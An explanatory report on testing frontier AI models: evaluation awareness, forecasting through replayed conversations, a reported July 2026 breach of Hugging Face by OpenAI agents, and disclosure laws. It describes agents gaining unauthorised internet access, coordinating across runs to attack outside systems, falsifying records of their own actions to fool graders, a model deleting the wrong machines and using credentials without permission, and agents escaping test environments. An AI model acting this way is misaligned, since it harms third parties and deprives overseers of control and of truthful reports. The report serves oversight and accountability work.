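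Developers eventually withdraw their models, and then outside researchers can't repeat a test. Anthropic calls a model "deprecated" when it still works but has a planned end date, and "retired" when requests to it fail. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page listed a notice period of at least six months for publicly released models. By November 2025, the Chinese version of the page, *模型棄用*, listed at least 60 days.

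Sixty days' notice may be enough for a business to switch models, but a study can take longer to write and review. By the time readers see a result they doubt, the model may no longer be available. METR had the same problem when it moved to its new task suite and could not rerun some of the older models.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies. The company has committed to preserving model weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but gives no date. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. Anthropic kept it available to paying users of its chat application and, on request, to others, so retirement doesn't have to end research on a model.

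Preserved weights help researchers replicate earlier tests, but they may not be enough. Repeating the July tests of Fable 5 would also require the classifiers in use that month, because they determined which questions the model answered.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid most of these problems. A researcher can keep a copy and run it years later, and the developer can't retune or withdraw it. Researchers can also study the model's internals, which Anthropic and OpenAI rarely allow. In GlobeBench, the six open-weight models failed to return a usable answer only once in 9,792 attempts, while the closed models failed 19% of the time, almost entirely because of Claude's refusals. Replication still requires the same settings and suitable hardware, and a company that hosts an open model can change how it runs.

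Tests of open-weight models can't replace tests of the strongest closed ones. The best open-weight model in GlobeBench, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 25.3%, about half of Astra's score. A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over its safeguards. If Anthropic released Fable 5's weights, it would in effect give everyone Mythos 5 and could not take it back.

For closed models, researchers can at least publish everything the model wrote. Saban and colleagues did this because the models that companies serve change over time, and promise only that others can recalculate the scores from the saved answers. Those answers are enough to find a grading error or to compare models on the tasks they all answered, but not to tell whether a model would give the same answers again.

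## Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use

A model may behave differently in real use than it did in a test. Failure rates on deliberately difficult tests don't carry over to ordinary use. Models also often recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and this can change their behaviour. Developers try to make testing more like real use by replaying real conversations with a new model before they release it. Incidents sometimes reveal behaviour that neither the tests nor the replays caught.

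### How often models recognise a test

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed separate copies of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it came from a test or real use. They also had a monitor (another model that reads the chain of thought) look for statements that GPT-5.2 was in an alignment test. A second monitor looked for metagaming (any reasoning about grading or oversight).

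| Source of the conversations | Judged a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. Yet its reasoning rarely mentioned being tested when it wasn't asked. It may recognise tests only when asked, or it may recognise them without writing that down. The reasoning text alone can't show which is true.

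Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for patterns of activity that distinguish tests from ordinary use, suppress those patterns, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This could detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so.

Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort. In its own monitoring, OpenAI found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 at the same effort level. Metagaming was especially common when OpenAI gave the model impossible coding tasks to see whether it would be honest about failing.

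### Why awareness weakens a good result

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails at a rate *u*. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured failure rate *f* is (1 − *a*) × *u*, so

*u* = *f* / (1 − *a*)

If a model never fails when it recognises a test, a measured failure rate of 1% with awareness of 41.1% would mean a rate of 1.7% in situations it takes for real, which is worse but not alarming. With awareness of 99%, the same measured rate would be compatible with a model that fails every time it doesn't recognise a test. The size of the correction therefore depends on whether models state most of the awareness they have, and GPT-5.2's ability to identify tests when asked is a reason to doubt that they do.

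This is a worst case, because a model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI suggests treating tests with stated metagaming much like contaminated ones. The comparison is sensible, because a contaminated score may still be right but is weaker evidence. OpenAI also uses a model to rate, from 0 to 100, how far the metagaming undermines each result. For example, a model's thoughts about how a program will check its code hardly matter if the test measures whether it can write in capital letters, but they could matter a great deal in a test of programming ability.

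Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may act carelessly because it believes nothing in its environment is real.

One of the tests behind OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol shows how hard such results are to interpret. It uses difficult tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in a part of the test software that the model was not supposed to touch. Sol tried to get it in most runs, and Astra never did. But in about half of its runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. The other runs still count in its favour, though they are a smaller sample, and Astra may have been aware of the grading in some of them without saying so. When OpenAI revised the card, it explained how this test relates to Astra's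 training and to the Hugging Face breach described below.

UK AISI got a less reassuring result in a simulated environment. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to TNW. Astra therefore looks better than Sol on one test of staying within its task and much worse on another. Evaluation awareness could explain part of the difference, as could the use of a single planted temptation in one of the tests. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test does not show that it stays within its task generally.

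### How far the reasoning text can be trusted

Measures of stated awareness work only if a model's reasoning text reveals what drives its behaviour, and monitors depend on this too. OpenAI tests whether it does by giving a monitor the reasoning and asking it to detect a particular behaviour. The score combines the share of bad cases the monitor catches with the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. On average, they did about equally well on Sol and GPT-5.5.

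Some of the individual scores behind the averages changed a lot for harmless reasons. The score for detecting destructive actions rose for Sol because the model described its planned deletions more openly, which doesn't mean it deleted more. The score for detecting false promises to continue working in the background fell, but each of Sol's results was based on only two to five bad cases. With two cases, a single miss by the monitor lowers the score from 100% to 50%.

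OpenAI also measures how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is desirable because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot disguise it. When the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 0.4%, but Sol reached 1.3%. The rate is still very low, but OpenAI was still investigating the increase when it published the card.

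OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, so a low rate of stated awareness or misbehaviour is less reassuring for Astra than for Sol. In simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the reasoning in the equivalent simulation for Sol. If it did the same for Astra, the number of flags may have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect. Monitors that watch only actions do not have this weakness, and Forkast reports that they did better on Astra than on Sol.

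### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Simulated deployment avoids most of the clues that give a test away, because it uses conversations that real people had with an earlier model. The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discards the rest.
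3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then labels each reply for each known kind, and the share of replies with a label becomes the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same labelling to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecast.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones, and metagaming was similarly rare. OpenAI uses the method alongside targeted tests and red-teaming, which are better for finding out how a model behaves under attack.

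OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour by replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.5. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 replies would contain about nine violations, give or take three, so OpenAI needs very large samples to detect a modest change in the rate.

Overall, OpenAI expected Sol to break its content policies about as often as GPT-5.5. It forecast two changes that seemed larger than noise, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in bad responses on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. Among ten categories with no real change, about one would pass this test by chance, so the two changes are tentative.

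OpenAI compared Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's simulated rates, although it also had GPT-5.5's real rates. If the simulation overstates the rate of a violation by 30% for both models, the error cancels out in the comparison.

### How accurate the forecasts are

OpenAI measures accuracy by dividing the larger of two rates by the smaller:

error = max(*r*₁ / *r*₂, *r*₂ / *r*₁)

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that forecasts of violation rates had a median error of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour, such as the model claiming to have done work it had not done. A forecast of 10 violations per 100,000 replies when the real rate is 12, or the reverse, is an error of 1.2 times.

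These figures come from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, so they measure how faithfully the simulation reproduces a past deployment. They do not measure the accuracy of the forecast for Sol, which has a further source of error because people may use a new model differently from the old one.

The GPT-5.5 card contained real forecasts, and the next card was the natural place to check them. OpenAI acknowledged there that it couldn't do so fairly, because it had changed its simulation so much that its new rates for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with the earlier estimates. It promised to prioritise such checks in future cards. Improving the method was reasonable, but a forecast is only useful for accountability if the developer keeps the old measuring procedure long enough to score it.

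In the best check, on GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the simulation after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods, one that used OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts and one that assumed every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

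The simulation predicted the direction of change much better than the difficult prompts did. Across several GPT-5 models, it was right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, while the prompts were right in 7. This is probably the most useful result for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The simulation did not predict exact rates convincingly better than the assumption that nothing would change. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and its average score was no better. GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many respects, which made the no-change assumption hard to improve on. Where rates had changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

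Across three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some violations are always hundreds of times more common than others, and even a crude forecast would get the order roughly right.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can fix. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a retrospective test, the audit identified calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But this was the only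 new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the test is little evidence of whether the audit would catch rarer kinds.

### What replayed conversations leave out

If a serious failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including at least one case (1 − e^−0.1). The main study also covered only part of ordinary use, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, the programming interface, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The method generates only one new reply per conversation, so it misses misbehaviour that develops over many exchanges.

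Long tasks with tools are the hardest to replay, because the new model might try to read a file or run a command that the old model never tried. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time and records of the tools' earlier responses. To check how realistic the simulation is, OpenAI has a model compare a simulated continuation with the real one and pick which is real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with the basic version of the simulation and 49.5% with all the improvements, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. For Sol the figure was 42%.

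This simulation, based on OpenAI employees' work, forecast that Sol would take more actions that a user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 would. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees began using Sol. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them and deleted three others without asking. In another, it used stored credentials without permission. OpenAI described the rates as low, but employees' coding tasks don't cover everything a model does inside the company, including its safety tests.

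Outsiders can't repeat any of this with private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The forecasts' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and they picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is modest, but the method would let an outsider compare models from several companies on the same conversations.

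### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym tasks broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others ran on Sol. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
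| About 26 May | Agents gain internet access they should not have; an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the affected system offline after an outage |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 card |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
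| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it finds the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports |

Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it three days after it ended. It knew then that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

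OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach soon after understanding it, but the earlier signs took much longer to become public. In late May, eight weeks before OpenAI's first disclosure, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signs as missed warnings, and OpenAI agrees that some should have led to an earlier response.

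The breach revealed behaviour that readers could not have expected from the main findings of the GPT-5.6 card. In its summary of the card, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, and that Sol had been unable to attack well-defended targets from start to finish on its own. Both statements may be true, but the summary did not mention agents in separate runs finding one another and pooling their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Together, the agents reached goals that a single agent probably could not have reached.

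Faulty tasks also played a part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or at least 269, are impossible to solve in the intended way. If so, OpenAI's models had obtained the flag in at least 71 tasks by some other route. Besides distorting the score, as they do in a coding benchmark, broken tasks here gave persistent agents a reason to look for ways around the test.

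### Two accounts of the same incident

Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), described agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to their tasks. In its August post, OpenAI also named cheating by looking up solutions as a main reason for the agents' behaviour. METR instead found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better, including evidence in OpenAI's own post. Most of the agents already had the flag. They had read that the grader would also examine how they had obtained it, so they kept trying to deceive a check that OpenAI had never built. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them. The agents also knew they were being tested, which is a reason not to assume that evaluation awareness always improves behaviour.

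METR's report also covers concealment, which OpenAI's post does not discuss. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified entries. The agents said they were trying to fool the grader, not people, but a falsified record misleads a human investigator just as much.

OpenAI's account says more about causes and remedies. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also says that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and a monitor is likely to do well on a case used to improve it. METR could not check these claims because training,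 safeguards and OpenAI's response were outside the scope of its investigation.

### What METR could and could not see

OpenAI chose the period METR studied, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first messages in May and the final week, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's team could not run the research model, which OpenAI had blocked access to, or search OpenAI's systems directly. The team worked from records OpenAI supplied.

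Those records improved as the work went on. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to an agent in its collection, and concluded that these agents had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's word that the records were complete.

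OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report other than its scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it chose some wording and redactions partly out of concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

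METR relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule that out. Using a model from another company for part of the analysis would have provided a check.

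METR had called for a fuller investigation before its report came out. According to The Decoder, such an investigation could take weeks or months and would also cover whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Only OpenAI has published answers to those questions for the Hugging Face breach.

### Other incidents, and the missing rate

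On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, some as early as April. Anthropic had published its card for Mythos 5 in June, between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure. The incident in UK AISI's cyber tests became public within a week of its discovery. METR notes that improvised message boards like those at OpenAI have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behaviour is not limited to one research model.

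These cases prove that the behaviour is possible, which a simulation of ordinary conversations could not have done, but they don't show how often it happens. Nobody outside the developers knows how many similar tests ended without trouble, and the public is more likely to hear about an incident when it affects another organisation. For example, Hugging Face would have had nothing to disclose if the OpenAI agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems.

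The rates known from the Hugging Face breach apply only to its conditions. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Some of the others refused on ethical grounds. The rate is so high partly because it excludes the much larger number of agents that never found the board. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' models have.

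To estimate how much those safeguards matter, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks its surroundings while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A 100-fold drop from a rate of 5%, for example, would still leave 500 attacks in a million such tasks, or 0.05%. Few customers ask for anything like ExploitGym, so the number in real use should be much smaller. A published rate for long agent tasks in real use would be more informative, and only the developers have the data to calculate it.

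## What the law requires developers to publish, and what only regulators see

Until recently, US developers published system cards mainly by choice. California made some of this disclosure mandatory on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The Act requires developers to publish some evidence about their most capable models and send some to state officials in confidence, but they can keep the rest private. The European Union divides the evidence in a similar way, but its officials can obtain more of it. New York and Illinois have passed laws that add duties from 2027 and 2028.

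### What California makes public at release

The Act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information counts as the report. Google's delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 did not break any such rule, but a large developer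 that did the same with a frontier model today would risk a penalty of up to $1 million.

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

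Most of a typical system card therefore remains voluntary. The Act doesn't require benchmark scores, hallucination rates or tests of how a model treats users at risk of self-harm. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) also object that disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage fall outside the definition.

Developers need only publish a summary, even for catastrophic risks. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could probably comply by stating that a model stayed below its threshold for cyberattacks, without giving the number of attempts, the harness or the effort level.

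Developers also have some control over when a report is due, because their own frameworks define when a modified model differs enough to need one. Whether a product like GPT-5.4 Pro needs its own report therefore depends partly on OpenAI's criteria. A restricted release such as Mythos 5 counts as a release because partners use the model. A model that only the developer uses needs no public report, which exempts the research model that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

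The Act does not require developers to log changes to system cards, so a developer can correct an ordinary benchmark score without telling anyone. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

### Redactions and omissions

Developers may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original information for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing. After their summer pilot at OpenAI, by contrast, METR and Redwood Research were not allowed to tell readers when something was missing.

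But a developer that only has to publish a summary can often leave out a detail instead of redacting it. It then does not have to explain the omission to readers, and the five-year rule does not clearly apply, because that rule covers redacted information.

### What goes to California officials in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where developers can submit these summaries and where both developers and members of the public can report incidents.

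A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
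- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The state's position is that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is easy to understand for the first three kinds of incident, which all require actual harm. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is far from 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

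The fourth kind is more debatable. METR found that agents had falsified records of their actions, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception. But the agents were trying to fool a grader, and the state would have to show that their deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

A law meant to give officials early warning therefore did not require a report on the year's best-known AI safety incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, thinks California should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the Act (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 November, the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona,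 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through a records request, because the Act exempts both. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models this large, so Cal OES may have to be vague to avoid revealing which company had an incident.

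Regulators can also receive confidential information from employees. The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation. Their reports are exempt from public records requests.

### What the European Union's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can choose to show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model they release. Each report contains the risk assessment and their reasons for considering the model safe enough.

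Signatories must also review their framework at least every 12 months and send the AI Office each update within five business days, as Zhu explains. A changelog must state how and why the framework changed.

The public is entitled to much less information than regulators. The Code calls for developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where the summaries are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and developers can remove sensitive information. A European reader may therefore learn more from the report a developer publishes to comply with California's law than from anything the Code requires it to publish.

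The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The power to demand documents matters most for the quality of evidence. If a model report gives only a success rate, European officials can ask for the transcripts behind it. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to do this. California's attorney general can investigate and sue, but usually does so after something has gone wrong.

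### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on California's law. It requires developers to report incidents to officials within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The deadline doesn't cover events outside the definition of an incident.

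Illinois's SB 315 was the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Annual audits of the developers it covers begin in 2028. California requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

Breaking the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 carries no penalty of its own. But if a large developer writes a promise into its safety framework, California's SB 53 requires it to keep that promise as long as the framework contains it. A developer that misleads the public about its practices may also face a lawsuit there under older laws.

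California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state wants an injunction and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

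On 4 September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws also urged leading developers to negotiate a voluntary common framework for pacing AI development, with independent verification. They presented it as a quick response while governments catch up, not as a substitute for legislation.

### Following one test result

Suppose that in March 2028 a large developer tests an unreleased model on a simulated company network. With its safeguards off, the model takes over the network in 6 of 20 runs, while its predecessor never succeeded. The developer decides that the model has crossed its threshold for cyberattacks. It starts using the model internally in April and releases it with extra safeguards in June. The developer has signed the EU code, and all the state laws apply to it.

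| Who learns of the result | When | In what detail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's testers | March | all 20 transcripts, the harness and the settings |
| Cal OES | in the next periodic summary, normally within about three months | a summary of the risk from internal use |
| EU AI Office | by the release in June | the model report, with the option to demand more |
| The public | at the release in June | a summary of the assessment and its result |
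| The Illinois auditor | at the next annual audit | up to the full record, depending on the auditor's access |

The developer might never publish the figure "6 of 20". It could report only that the model had crossed the threshold and that new safeguards were in place. Readers would not know whether the model had succeeded once or 20 times, or how uncertain the result was. With 6 successes in 20 runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate is roughly 15% to 52%.

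None of the incident deadlines would apply, because the model did what the test asked in a simulated network. If the developer decided not to release the model, it would not have to publish a report. The summary for Cal OES might then be the only account of the test that anyone outside the company receives before the next audit.

Suppose in one run the model escapes the simulation and steals passwords from a real company, but nobody is hurt. Judging by the state's position on Hugging Face, the developer would probably not have to report this to Cal OES. The public might hear about it only if the victim noticed the theft and disclosed it.

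### Should developers justify changes or list them?

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a justification explains why a framework changed without identifying each change. A developer could rewrite 40 commitments and justify all the changes with one paragraph about the need for flexibility. Someone who relied on one of those commitments would still have to search the new version for it. The EU changelog must describe how the framework changed as well as why, but a general description may satisfy that rule.

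Revisions made after the Act took effect show no improvement over earlier ones. Developers left 60% of material changes without a clear announcement in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. With so few revisions, this is weak evidence about the law's effect, as Zhu acknowledges. One of the five later revisions is by the South Korean company Naver, which the Act may not cover.

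A justification is more useful than a list of changes in one respect, because anyone with both versions of a framework can work out what changed, as Zhu did, but only the developer can explain why.

Readers need the old version to work out what changed, however, and the Act doesn't require developers to keep superseded frameworks online. In its separate compliance framework, Anthropic promises both a changelog and justifications within 30 days. The changelog describes four versions published between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

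Zhu is right that a justification alone is weaker for anyone who wants to hold a developer to a particular promise. This has mattered more since January, because a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework, and deleting a promise from the framework also removes the legal duty to keep it. The best rule would require a marked-up copy, a short reason for each material change, and continued access to the old version. This would add little work for developers, since they need to compare the two versions anyway.

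A developer can apply a changed framework for up to 30 days before publishing the change, so readers may rely on a promise that no longer applies. The AI Office would normally learn of the change about three weeks earlier. The Act doesn't define "material modification", so developers initially judge which changes count.

### How much needs to be confidential?

California's legislature exempted incident reports from records requests because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Brundage and colleagues add that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They suggest publishing summarised or redacted audit reports and giving the full versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid, because a company that expects every report to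 make the news has a reason to write vaguely or investigate less thoroughly.

These are good arguments for withholding methods, such as a way to exploit an unpatched flaw or a prompt that defeats a classifier, but much weaker arguments for withholding basic numbers. In the invented example, the transcripts could help an attacker, but the figure "6 of 20" would not.

The complaint in the lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, the public had not heard about roughly two-thirds of them. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. But publishing the total would not have helped anyone attack OpenAI, and it would have shown that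 the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated failure.

The complaint also made public an allegation about OpenAI's response on 20 September, when an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. This information would help in judging OpenAI's monitoring without revealing how to escape.

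Regulators can also lack information that developers withhold from the public. The California attorney general's office served a subpoena in September and says it still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes OpenAI's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pennsylvania is among 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

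OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, it called its efforts since the breach "extensive and transparent", said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI has published more about the breach than SB 53 required.

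*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) uses its title to describe SB 53's approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step but recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES, so the group has ties to both developers and government.

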